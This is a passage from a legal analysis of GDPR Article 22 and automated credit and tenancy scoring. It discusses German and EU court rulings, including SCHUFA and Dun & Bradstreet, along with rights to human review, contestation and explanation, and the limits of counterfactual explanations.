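In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) made proof fairly easy for the person affected. It presumed that a company that pays for an agency's services is decisively influenced by the score, unless someone shows otherwise. In July 2025, the higher regional court in Munich was stricter. It required a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring to show concretely that another party's decision in the claimant's own case had rested wholly or at least decisively on the score (OLG München, 2025). Another German ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that the mere possibility that a score had influenced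 somebody was not enough.

The higher regional court in Bamberg adopted the strictest reading of Article 22 in January 2026. According to OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a person can object to automated scoring under Article 22 only if the automated decision has direct legal effect without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with SCHUFA, where the CJEU treated the score as a decision even though a lender stood between the agency and OQ.

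On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, largely settled the dispute over proof. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a law firm's account of the judgment, describes a man who had received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him over twelve months. On enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more and had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him.

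The BGH disagreed on that last point. It accepted that calculating a score is a decision, even before the agency sends the score to anyone, and that the decision is solely automated. But it held that the score significantly affects a person only if a third party relies largely on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA also calculated a "basic score", which it said it gave only to the man himself. If so, the basic score is not covered. The court sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported.

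The BGH then made the reliance much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an adverse contractual decision close to that time. The court will then presume that the decision rested largely on the score unless the agency undermines the presumption. The BGH reasoned that a right under EU law must be enforceable in practice, and that none of the three parties involved had all the information. It expressly departed from the stricter approach of several higher courts, including Munich's. It was also not persuaded by the argument that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves, since such a duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

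In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the judgment, Hubrig (2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule, where the score is the lightning and the refusal that follows is the thunder. Hubrig welcomes the presumption because banks and SCHUFA had long sent rejected customers back and forth between them. But she objects that the BGH has turned a right to information into a tool for limiting damage, because people can now find out how the calculation works only after it has lost them a loan or a flat.

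The criticism is persuasive. The BGH resolved Binns and Veale's third complication in favour of realised effects, at least for claims to information. Someone who suspects a mistake in their score and wants to correct it before applying for a flat cannot use Article 22 to learn how the agency weighted the data. However, the BGH did not decide that a supervisory authority must wait for a refusal before acting against an agency. The CJEU's view that the prohibition applies without anyone invoking it suggests that the authority does not have to wait.

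Austria's courts use the same test. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's highest administrative court, the appellant asked whether a person's right to information must relate to a specific decision, or whether it was enough that the appellant might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The court restated the SCHUFA rule that profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides a third party and the person is significantly affected.

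A person who doesn't know which company made the decision can also complain about more than one rather than guess, but only about companies they have heard of. In August 2024 the privacy organisation noyb brought an Article 22 complaint on one person's behalf against both a credit bureau, KSV1870, and an energy supplier. The Austrian authority dealt with both companies in a single decision (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

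The German legislature responded to SCHUFA with a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to achieve it. An authorising law can give agencies the exception they need, but a court would still have to determine which scores are decisions.

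### Legal or similarly significant effects

In SCHUFA, the score was significant only because a refusal usually followed it. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines remain the main authority on the separate question of how serious the later step has to be.

Under the guidelines, as Davis and Schwemer quote them, a decision has a legal effect if it affects someone's legal status, their rights under a contract, or their legal rights, such as the freedom to vote or take legal action. Examples include cancelling a contract, granting or denying a social benefit provided by law, and refusing someone entry to a country.

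An effect is similarly significant if the decision could do one of the following:

- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- affect the person for a long time or permanently
- in the most extreme case, exclude people or discriminate against them

The guidelines mention decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places. Privacy International (2017) criticised parts of the draft but agreed with its interpretation of significant effects. The criteria are rather loose. Being refused a flat affects a person leaving a shelter on Friday far more than a person with nine other viewings that week. A letting platform usually can't tell such applicants apart, so in practice it has to assume that a refusal may be significant for anyone.

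Article 22 can apply to simple software. Mike describes a 2019 decision in which the Finnish data protection ombudsman applied it to a rule that the lender Svea Ekonomi used to exclude credit applicants automatically by age. The ombudsman observed that age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the article by replacing a complex model with a single cut-off.

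The guidelines cover effects a decision could have, while the BGH considered only whether a score had already affected someone. The two standards are reasonably consistent for a refusal, which harms the applicant as soon as the platform sends it. They are less consistent for a fraud flag that has been on file for two years without anyone consulting it. The flag could exclude its subject from housing, which meets the guidelines' description, but the BGH would see no significant effect because nobody has relied on it.

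### Adding small effects together

Automated systems can do a lot of harm through small steps. A letting platform might show an applicant new listings an hour after others see them, place the applicant's messages lower in landlords' inboxes, and ask for one extra document each time. None of these steps would be significant on its own, but after four months of them the applicant may still have no home.

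Mike argues that such steps can trigger Article 22 together if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is substantial. If a controller splits a process into minor steps so that no single step looks decisive, courts should look at the substance of the process. To limit the argument, Mike distinguishes not being selected on one occasion from a change to a person's standing within a system. Missing out on one flat because the software ranked another applicant higher would fall below the threshold, but a mark that lowers the applicant's position for every future flat would exceed it because it affects access to later opportunities.

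This fairly describes what regulators have been willing to do, as in the Italian authority's treatment of Deliveroo's ranking of riders. It also suits the purpose of Article 22, because losing a livelihood gradually leaves a person as badly off as losing it in a day.

Article 22(1), however, refers to "a decision" in the singular that has a significant effect, and an accumulation of small steps is not obviously a decision. If there is a ranking or a mark, courts can treat it as the decision and the small disadvantages as its effects, which is roughly what the Italian authority did. It is also hard to say when a series of small effects becomes significant, and a controller needs to know this in advance if the article forbids it to continue.

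Adding effects across organisations is harder still. In the same month, an insurer might raise someone's premium slightly, a phone company might ask them for a deposit, and a letting platform might move them down its list. The person may be much worse off, but none of the three companies knows what the others did. If a court added the effects together, it would find each company in breach of the prohibition only because of what unrelated companies had done. SCHUFA already makes a credit agency's duties depend on other companies' conduct, but those companies are the agency's customers, and it can ask them how they use its scores.

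Mike's examples all concern steps that one organisation controls or at least arranges. Adding the effects of those steps together is a modest extension of the law, but nothing in SCHUFA supports doing so when organisations act independently.

### Several outputs and none that dominates

The CJEU considered a case with one score and one lender, in which an insufficient score nearly always led to a refusal. Many chains are less clear. Suppose the letting platform adds checks of past rent payments and employment history, so that its software now gives about equal weight to five outputs from five companies. Good results on the other checks can outweigh a poor result on one, so the platform does not draw strongly on any single output.

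If SCHUFA is applied literally, none of the five outputs is a decision. The Court tied its conclusion to strong reliance at each stage of its argument. In the passage about the gap in protection, for example, it said that the score affects people to the extent that a third party draws strongly on it. Each supplier could truthfully say that the platform often accepts people who do poorly on its check. The applicant would have no Article 22 rights against any of the suppliers, even though the five outputs together determined the result.

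Whether Article 22 covers a supplier also depends on how the platform combines the outputs. If its software refuses anyone who fails even one of the five checks, each output looks like the score in SCHUFA, because a bad result always leads to a refusal. If the software averages the results, each output looks like a minor factor. A supplier could therefore fall under Article 22, or drop out of it, because the platform changed a setting, even if the supplier's own system stayed the same. The platform and its suppliers would also have a reason to prefer several weak signals to one strong one, which is the kind of circumvention that worried the Court.

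The opposing reading is that the combined score is the decision. The software turns five outputs into one number that evaluates the applicant, and a refusal follows if the number is too low. The number is the result of automated profiling, and the person or software that refuses the applicant draws strongly on it. The Court's concept of a decision is broad, so it should not matter whether the number comes from raw bank data or from other companies' scores. A credit score itself combines many items of data, few of which would decide anything alone, and nobody in SCHUFA suggested that this prevented it from being a decision.

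This is the better reading wherever a combined score exists. If a separate company produces the score and sells it to landlords, that company is in the same position as SCHUFA. If the platform produces the score and an employee makes the final choice, the reading is a little less certain, because the Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties. But the Court's interpretation of "decision" did not depend on the number of parties, and the platform should not be able to avoid the article by keeping the score in-house.

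The applicant's gain is limited, though. The combined score is the decision of the platform, or of whoever combined the outputs, so the five suppliers remain outside Article 22. If the mistake lies in the fraud flag, the platform may be able to explain that the flag counted for a fifth of the result, but generally not why the screening company raised it. The CJEU brought credit agencies under Article 22 partly because the decision-maker lacked this kind of information. The same problem arises when the combined score, rather than the agency's score, counts as the decision.

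The BGH's presumption might help here, because all five companies sent an output to the platform and the refusal followed within minutes. If a German court applied the presumption to each company, every supplier would have to show that the platform had not relied mainly on its output. Each could try to do so by pointing to the other four, and they might all succeed, since on these facts they would all be right. The applicant would then still be unable to identify any supplier's output as the decision. A court could refuse to let suppliers rebut the presumption in this way, but the BGH's case involved a single agency, so it did not have to consider the question.

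Some chains have no combined score either. For example, a bank's fraud software might freeze a tenant's account by mistake, causing a rent payment to fail. The landlord's accounting system reports the missed payment to a credit agency, whose software lowers the tenant's score, and the next letting platform refuses the tenant. Each system responded to the one before it, and nobody looked at the outputs together. The tenant can treat the last score as a decision if the platform drew strongly on it, and perhaps the account freeze as another. But the agency calculated its score correctly from the record it received, and the bank may have unfrozen the account months ago.

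## Human intervention and contestation, step by step

Suppose the flat applicant challenges the platform's refusal but not the scores behind it. The applicant doesn't yet know that the fraud-screening company has confused them with someone of the same name. Suppose also that the platform can rely on the contract exception, since Article 22(3) applies only if an exception allowed its software to refuse people. Article 22(3) lists the applicant's rights in half a sentence, and for almost everything else the applicant depends on the GDPR's general rules about requests, complaints and compensation.

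### The request and the time limit

The applicant can write to the platform in any form, and the GDPR sets no deadline for contesting a decision. Article 12 requires the platform to make it easy for people to use their rights and normally to act on requests free of charge. The platform may charge a fee or refuse only if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

But the applicant may not know that they can ask. The platform must disclose that it makes automated decisions. Article 13 also requires it to tell people about rights such as access, rectification and objection, but does not list the rights in Article 22(3). The regulators' 2017 guidelines suggest that the decision message include a link to an appeals process, with a timescale and a named contact, but only as good practice. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a more demanding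 research model, in which telling people about a decision and telling them that they can contest it are separate steps, both of which come before the explanation and the review.

Under Article 12(3), the platform must tell the applicant what it has done about the request without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if the complexity or number of requests requires it, but it must tell the applicant about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If the request arrives on 5 March, the answer is due by 5 April, or by 5 June with an extension. A platform that takes no action, perhaps because it maintains that an employee had already considered the application, must explain why within the first month and tell the applicant that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

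These limits apply to all the data subject's rights. They suit a request for a copy of a file but are too long for a dispute about a flat, because no landlord with 200 applicants will keep a flat empty until June. Nothing in the GDPR suspends a decision while somebody reviews it. The closest provision is Article 18, which lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data require the controller to restrict its use of the data while it checks their accuracy. That might stop the platform from using the fraud flag against the applicant's next application, but it would not oblige the landlord to wait. An applicant who needs the flat held would have to ask a national court for an interim order. The lack of suspension is even more serious when a decision takes away something a person already has, as when Uber blocks a driver's account.

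### The statement and the review

The applicant has a right to express a point of view, but the GDPR does not specify how and doesn't require a hearing. If they send a copy of their passport and a reference from their last landlord, the guidelines require the reviewer to take this additional information into account. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, find that this requirement is the only difference between a reviewer who acts on request and one who takes part before the decision.

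Article 22(3) does not specify what question the reviewer must answer. A reviewer might check only whether the software applied the platform's rules correctly, which it did, because the flag was marked "high" and the rules reject anyone with a high flag. Another might consider from scratch whether this person would be a reliable tenant, and would notice that the date of birth in the passport does not match the one on the flag. The guidelines favour the fuller review but do not bind courts. A full review can also be difficult. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who observes that a human can check a decision that simply adds up one person's data, but will struggle to justify departing from a system that relies on complex relationships in very large datasets.

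The GDPR also does not require the reviewer to be independent. The intervention takes place "on the part of the controller", so the platform may choose one of its own employees, perhaps even the one who configured the software. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) tries to derive stronger protection from the word "contest", which goes back to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the stage at which the parties fixed the terms of their dispute before judgment. On this reading, the controller must set up an internal procedure in which the person can be heard, produce evidence and get a decision from someone equally distant from both sides. This would be a good procedure, but one verb is weak support for such detailed requirements, and it is hard to see how the platform's own employee could be equally distant from the platform and the applicant.

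After the review, the platform must tell the applicant the outcome. It is unclear whether it must also give reasons for confirming the refusal. Article 12(4) requires a controller to give reasons when it takes no action on a request, but a platform that has reviewed the decision can argue that it did act. A message saying that a member of staff has looked at the application and the decision stands might therefore be enough under Article 12. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but the recital is not binding by itself, so the applicant would have to rely on the separate right to information about the logic of the decision.

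### Complaint, court action and damages

An applicant who is unhappy with the answer can complain to a supervisory authority under Article 77, sue the platform under Article 79, or do both. The authority must report on the complaint's progress or outcome within three months, but it does not have to finish by then. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, noyb complained about the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier on 29 August 2024, and the Austrian authority ruled almost 13 months later, on 25 September 2025. It found the automated scoring unlawful, restricted the processing immediately and ordered both companies to disclose more.

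A supervisory authority can order the platform to carry out a review, correct data or stop the processing, and it can impose a fine, which goes to the state. But it cannot make the landlord accept a tenant. The CJEU held in 2024 that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers after an infringement if they are not needed to fix the problem.

A wrong decision may also be lawful. Article 22(3) lets the applicant challenge the refusal but does not entitle them to a reversal. If the platform had a valid exception, reviewed the application properly and still turned away a reliable tenant, it may have complied with the article. The applicant would then need to find another rule that the platform broke, such as a law against discrimination or the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

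Article 82 provides compensation for material and non-material damage caused by an infringement. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the claimant must show actual damage, not just an infringement, though the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness. According to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*, the regional court in Bremen awarded 1,000 euros to a man whose automated SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance. The flat applicant would find it hard to claim for losing the flat, because 199 other people also wanted it, but distress might be easier to prove.

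### What it means to contest a decision

Legal scholars disagree about how much the right to contest adds to human review. Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats this right as the core remedy in Article 22. On this account, a controller must at least provide human intervention so that people can contest a decision, and a chance to talk to an employee is not enough.

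Bayamlıoğlu explains the difference with a distinction from contract law. An obligation of conduct requires a reasonable effort, while an obligation of result requires achieving the outcome. The duties to inform people about their data are closer to obligations of conduct. The right to contest requires a result, namely a procedure in which somebody hears and decides the objection. However much the platform discloses, it has not complied if the applicant still cannot challenge the refusal. It must make its decisions contestable or stop automating them. Merely telling the applicant that the decision stands would not be enough, because Bayamlıoğlu thinks the controller must consider the merits of the objection and justify its answer.

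The "result" is a decision on the objection, and Bayamlıoğlu accepts that Article 22(3) provides no standards for judging who is right. Those have to come from the law that governs the subject of the decision, such as labour, consumer or insurance law. Bayamlıoğlu also sets out what people need to know before they can contest a decision effectively:

- which facts about them the system used
- what rules turned its findings into a decision
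- what consequences the decision has in its context
- which organisations are accountable, and how they work together

The last item matters most at the letting platform. One organisation may have collected the wrong data and another may have analysed them badly, so an applicant may have grounds for challenge that concern different organisations. The applicant's passport is strong evidence against the screening company's flag, but the applicant can use it well only if they know that the company exists and what it told the platform.

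In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) classify contestation procedures into four types along two axes. The first axis runs from rules to standards. A rule fixes the details in advance, such as how to complain and how long the company has to respond, while a standard grants a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers. The second axis runs from procedure to substance, depending on whether the law only provides a process or also defines the grounds on which a person can win. For example, a procedural rule might give the platform 14 days to answer a challenge, and a substantive rule might add that the applicant wins if the fraud flag belongs to somebody else.

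Article 22(3) looks like a procedural standard, with the time limit in Article 12 as one of the few fixed rules. The company that made the decision designs the procedure for challenging it. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is much more detailed. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within 90 days. Until then, the issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount. A law like this is less flexible, but the cardholder can read it and know what to do.

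### Why an explanation may not be enough

The debate about Article 22 has concentrated on explanations. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) warns that explanations can placate people without helping them contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a more formal reason for doubt. It distinguishes contestation, which requires evidence that the decision was wrong, from recourse, where a person accepts that the decision was right and wants to know how to get a better result next time.

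In their model, a company approves a person if the probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, is above a threshold. The company has to estimate this probability using a predictive model and the data it has. Suppose a lender's threshold is 90%, and it refuses an applicant because its software estimates 86%, when the true facts about the applicant support an estimate of 94%. The refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it epistemically contestable. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal is also normatively contestable, because the lender wants to lend to people who repay.

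Common explanations cannot establish either kind of error. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have reversed the result. The platform might say that it would have accepted the applicant if they had earned 20 euros more a month. The applicant may reasonably object that 20 euros should make no difference. If that is right, the software has misjudged one of two almost identical people, but perhaps its mistake was that it would have accepted the slightly richer one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. Even when people's intuitions are correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near their case.

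They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong. If the applicant can prove that the fraud flag concerns another person, and the software accepts the applicant once the platform removes the flag, the refusal should be reversed. To find such errors, people would need to see their data and test corrected values in the model.

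New evidence, such as a landlord's letter showing five years of punctual rent payments, can also justify overturning a decision that was reasonable given the data the software had. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the models make the best possible use of it. In practice, a platform rarely has a model that can process such a letter, so the applicant must persuade a human that it matters, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

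The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A company could often have trained many models that performed about as well as the one it chose. If 60 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would accept, either the 60 or the 40 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This calculation assumes that the data are correct and that the company has no good reason to prefer its own model.

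Freiesleben and colleagues argue, cautiously, that the GDPR already entitles people to all this evidence. Their claim is well supported for new evidence, since Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view and the accuracy principle supports correcting data. It is much less clear that a company must train dozens of other models to find out whether their results differ. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost, but reply that a company unable to support contestation perhaps should not automate the decision. Their approach also works best when both sides want the right answer, and they leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. In the flat case, the applicant could test what the platform's software would do without the fraud flag, but not what would have changed the flag, because the screening company's system calculates it.

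### Using the three rights separately

Article 22(3) uses "and" to join human intervention, the chance to put one's own view, and contestation, so it is unclear whether a person may use just one of these rights. As Bayamlıoğlu recounts, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi considered several readings and preferred to treat each right as enforceable on its own. This seems right, because somebody may want a person to check for an obvious mistake without preparing a case, or may want to describe their circumstances without asking for a new decision. Bayamlıoğlu accepts that being heard has value in itself, but objects to the three scholars' suggestion that a challenge need not go further if it is unlikely to succeed.

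If people can use the rights separately, an applicant who asks for human intervention may lose the right to contest the decision. Sarra points out that a proper human reviewer has the power to change the result. Once the reviewer has confirmed or replaced the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, and a controller could argue that Article 22 no longer applies.

An applicant who contests the decision without asking for a human risks having software decide the dispute as well. Sarra notes that the wording of Article 22 does not clearly prevent a controller from doing this if one of the exceptions covers the second decision. The applicant could contest that decision and receive a third automated one. Only a request for human intervention would end the sequence, and on the argument above it would also end the right to contest.

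Sarra avoids this result by ranking the rights by strength. Contestation is the strongest and can include the others, so a person who has used a weaker right can still contest. The wording supports the same conclusion more directly, because the right is to contest "the decision", which here is the refusal that the software sent. A later review does not change how the platform made that decision. If it did, a platform could defeat the right to contest by providing another safeguard from the same sentence. A token review would not raise the problem, because it leaves the decision solely automated.

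If the reviewer properly considers the applicant's objections and decides again to refuse, a human has made the new decision. The applicant probably cannot use Article 22(3) to demand another review, and would have to turn to the supervisory authority or a court. It is therefore sensible to use all three rights in the same letter, so that the reviewer has the applicant's evidence and objections from the start.

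### Use and enforcement

The GDPR does not require controllers to report how many people contest automated decisions or how often a review changes the result. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases that reached a regulator or a court, which are unlikely to be typical.

The clearest recent example is from Hamburg, where the data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and the company did not give them enough information when they asked for reasons. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks it 253rd of 3,059 recorded fines.

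These customers had a very strong case for a human review, but the authority fined the company for informing them poorly. The authority did not say in its announcement whether anybody reopened the applications or whether the customers got their cards. Berlin's regulator had fined a bank 300,000 euros in May 2023 over another automated credit-card refusal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* also describes that infringement as a lack of transparency. A regulator can establish fairly easily that a company failed to answer a customer's questions. Judging a human review is harder because the regulator has to find out what the reviewer considered and how seriously.

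Regulators have sometimes enforced the safeguards in Article 22(3). Lazcoz and de Hert report that the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros, partly for failing to provide them. But they still describe Article 22 as an "unenforceable second-class right" that is little used, like its predecessor in the 1995 directive. They argue that an individual right depends on people being in a position to challenge automated processing, and that the evidence does not show they are. Such a right also reveals little about whether a review was any good.

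Lazcoz and de Hert wrote in 2022, before SCHUFA and the 2026 fine against Uber, and "unenforceable" is now too strong for Article 22 as a whole, because regulators and courts enforce the prohibition and the duties to inform. It still fits human review fairly well, since few published cases have tested whether a controller's review was adequate. A person who has lost a flat or a credit card also has little reason to spend a year on a complaint when they can apply elsewhere next week.

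### One decision, one person, one controller

If the challenge succeeds, the platform's reviewer compares the passport with the fraud flag, sees that they belong to different people and accepts the application. The applicant has then obtained everything that Article 22(3) offers, which is a review of a single decision that one controller made about one person.

The platform does not have to find out why the flag was wrong, so its reviewer can disregard the flag without asking the screening company to examine the system that matched the two names. The screening company does not owe the applicant a review just because the platform reversed its refusal. The applicant can ask the company to correct its data, or contest the flag as a separate decision if the platform drew strongly on it, but either is a new request to a different controller.

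The reversal also has no effect on decisions by other companies that received the same flag. If an insurer used it to reject the applicant in February, that rejection remains in place after the platform reverses its own decision in April. The platform may not know about the insurer, and Article 22(3) does not require it to find out. The GDPR's separate duty to notify recipients of corrections would not help if the platform ignored the flag but nobody corrected it.

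Article 22(3) helps other people affected by the same fault only if they invoke it themselves. If the matching error caused the platform to refuse 400 people and eight of them contested successfully, the other 392 refusals would stand. Once the platform knows about the fault, the GDPR's general duties of accuracy and accountability may require it to act, but the eight cannot use their right to contest to have the other cases reopened. Lazcoz and de Hert cite Reuben Binns's argument that relying on individual challenges favours people who already have the resources to make them. Binns adds that complaints reveal only some of a system's mistakes, since people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to contest it.

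Lazcoz and de Hert would therefore treat human intervention as part of the controller's own accountability, and use the data protection impact assessment to check continuously whether that intervention works. A platform that did this could notice that its reviewers kept overturning refusals based on the same fraud flag, and change its rules for everyone. This would help the other 392 people more than the right to contest does. But the platform would be assessing its own processing, and its records would show only that the flags were wrong, while the cause would still be in the screening company's matching system.

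## What a person can find out about the decision

The flat applicant cannot contest the fraud flag without knowing that it exists, and the refusal gave no reason. To find out, they must rely on the information rights in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people certain things without being asked, and Article 15, the right of access, requires them to answer when somebody asks.

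### Notices and access requests

Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require a company to tell the person about any automated decision-making that Article 22 covers. "At least in those cases", it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the decision-making for the person. Article 13 applies to data that the company collects from the person, such as the details on the platform's application form, and requires the company to give this information when it obtains the data. Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere, such as the credit score, and normally allows the company up to a month. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to the same information on request.

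The three provisions use almost the same words, but what an applicant can learn from each depends on when it applies. The applicant reads the platform's notice, if at all, before the software refuses them, so the notice can only describe how the software treats applicants in general. After the refusal, the applicant can make an access request and ask about that particular result. They are also entitled to a copy of their data.

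For years, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions create a right to an explanation, a phrase that appears only in the non-binding recital 71. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to one. Others, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, derived the right from the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". France and Hungary wrote it into their national laws, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues*. The CJEU ended the dispute in February 2025, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an Article 22 decision is made and of its result.

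### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025) concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was too little for CK to understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of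 Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. In the expert's view, the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
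- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

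The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly express their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible. A company cannot comply merely by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is too complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much her result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

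This standard suits a customer who wants to know what went wrong, but a short explanation is harder to check than a formula. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It dealt with the conflicting results separately. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK could obtain that profile under her ordinary right to a copy of her data. The company would also have to explain why the profile differed from the score it had sent her. Explaining a calculation it had not used for the refusal would not satisfy Article 15.

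The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access to information where it would compromise a trade secret of the controller or a third party. Under EU law, a company that considers information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see, though secrecy should not leave the person with no information at all. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

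So a company can no longer decide for itself that its trade secrets outweigh a person's right of access. But the authority or court only becomes involved if the person takes the matter there, and a person may give up when a company answers an access request by citing a trade secret. CK persisted, but the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the ruling that was supposed to get her an explanation, and her case then went back to the court in Vienna.

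### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about different personal data resembles a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have reversed the result. In Wachter and colleagues' definition, the explanation gives new values for some variables that would have produced a different score if "all other variables had remained constant".

A modern model may contain millions of connected variables, which a layperson cannot be expected to follow. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the result depends on facts about the person, so the company can keep the model to itself. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They recommended offering several, because the smallest change that would alter the result is not always one the person can make. They also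 wanted companies to provide these explanations whether or not Article 22 covered the decision.

The condition that everything else stays constant causes trouble when a second system is involved. Fraud flag aside, suppose the letting platform gives applicants one point for every 100 euros of monthly income and one for every 20 points of their credit score, and accepts anyone with at least 55 points. The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month and has a credit score of 540, which gives them 51 points. The platform truthfully explains that it would have accepted them with an income of 2,800 euros.

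The applicant finds a job that pays 2,800 euros and applies again. But the credit agency's system treats a recent change of employer as a risk and lowers the score by 80 points.

| | Monthly income | Credit score | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the refusal | 2,400 euros | 540 | 24 + 27 = 51 | Refused |
| In the explanation | 2,800 euros | 540 | 28 + 27 = 55 | Accepted |
| After the new job | 2,800 euros | 460 | 28 + 23 = 51 | Refused |

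The explanation described the platform's software correctly but was useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can change several variables together, such as income and career, to describe a more realistic situation. A bank can do this if its own model contains both variables, but the platform can't, because it receives the credit score as a finished number and doesn't know how the agency treats new jobs. Letting the applicant try different values in the platform's software, as Freiesleben and colleagues propose, wouldn't help either. The software would still return 55 if the applicant entered the higher income.

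The explanation is more reliable for contesting a mistake. If the applicant had been earning 2,800 euros all along and the platform had recorded the wrong figure, correcting it would produce 55 points without any change of employer, unless the credit agency had used the same wrong figure. In that case, the correction might change the credit score too.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

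State and colleagues asked specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions whether the explanations that computer scientists produce would meet the law's requirements. They contacted around thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and conducted six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts were asked to imagine being the legal consultant of a bank whose software had refused credit to a customer. The software was a real model, trained on German credit data, that classified about 81.5% of test cases correctly.

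Each expert saw a chart of the data that mattered most to the model overall, and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three explanations were a chart of how much each item of data had contributed, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one for the actual result and one for the opposite result. The experts assessed the explanations for two customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misjudged.

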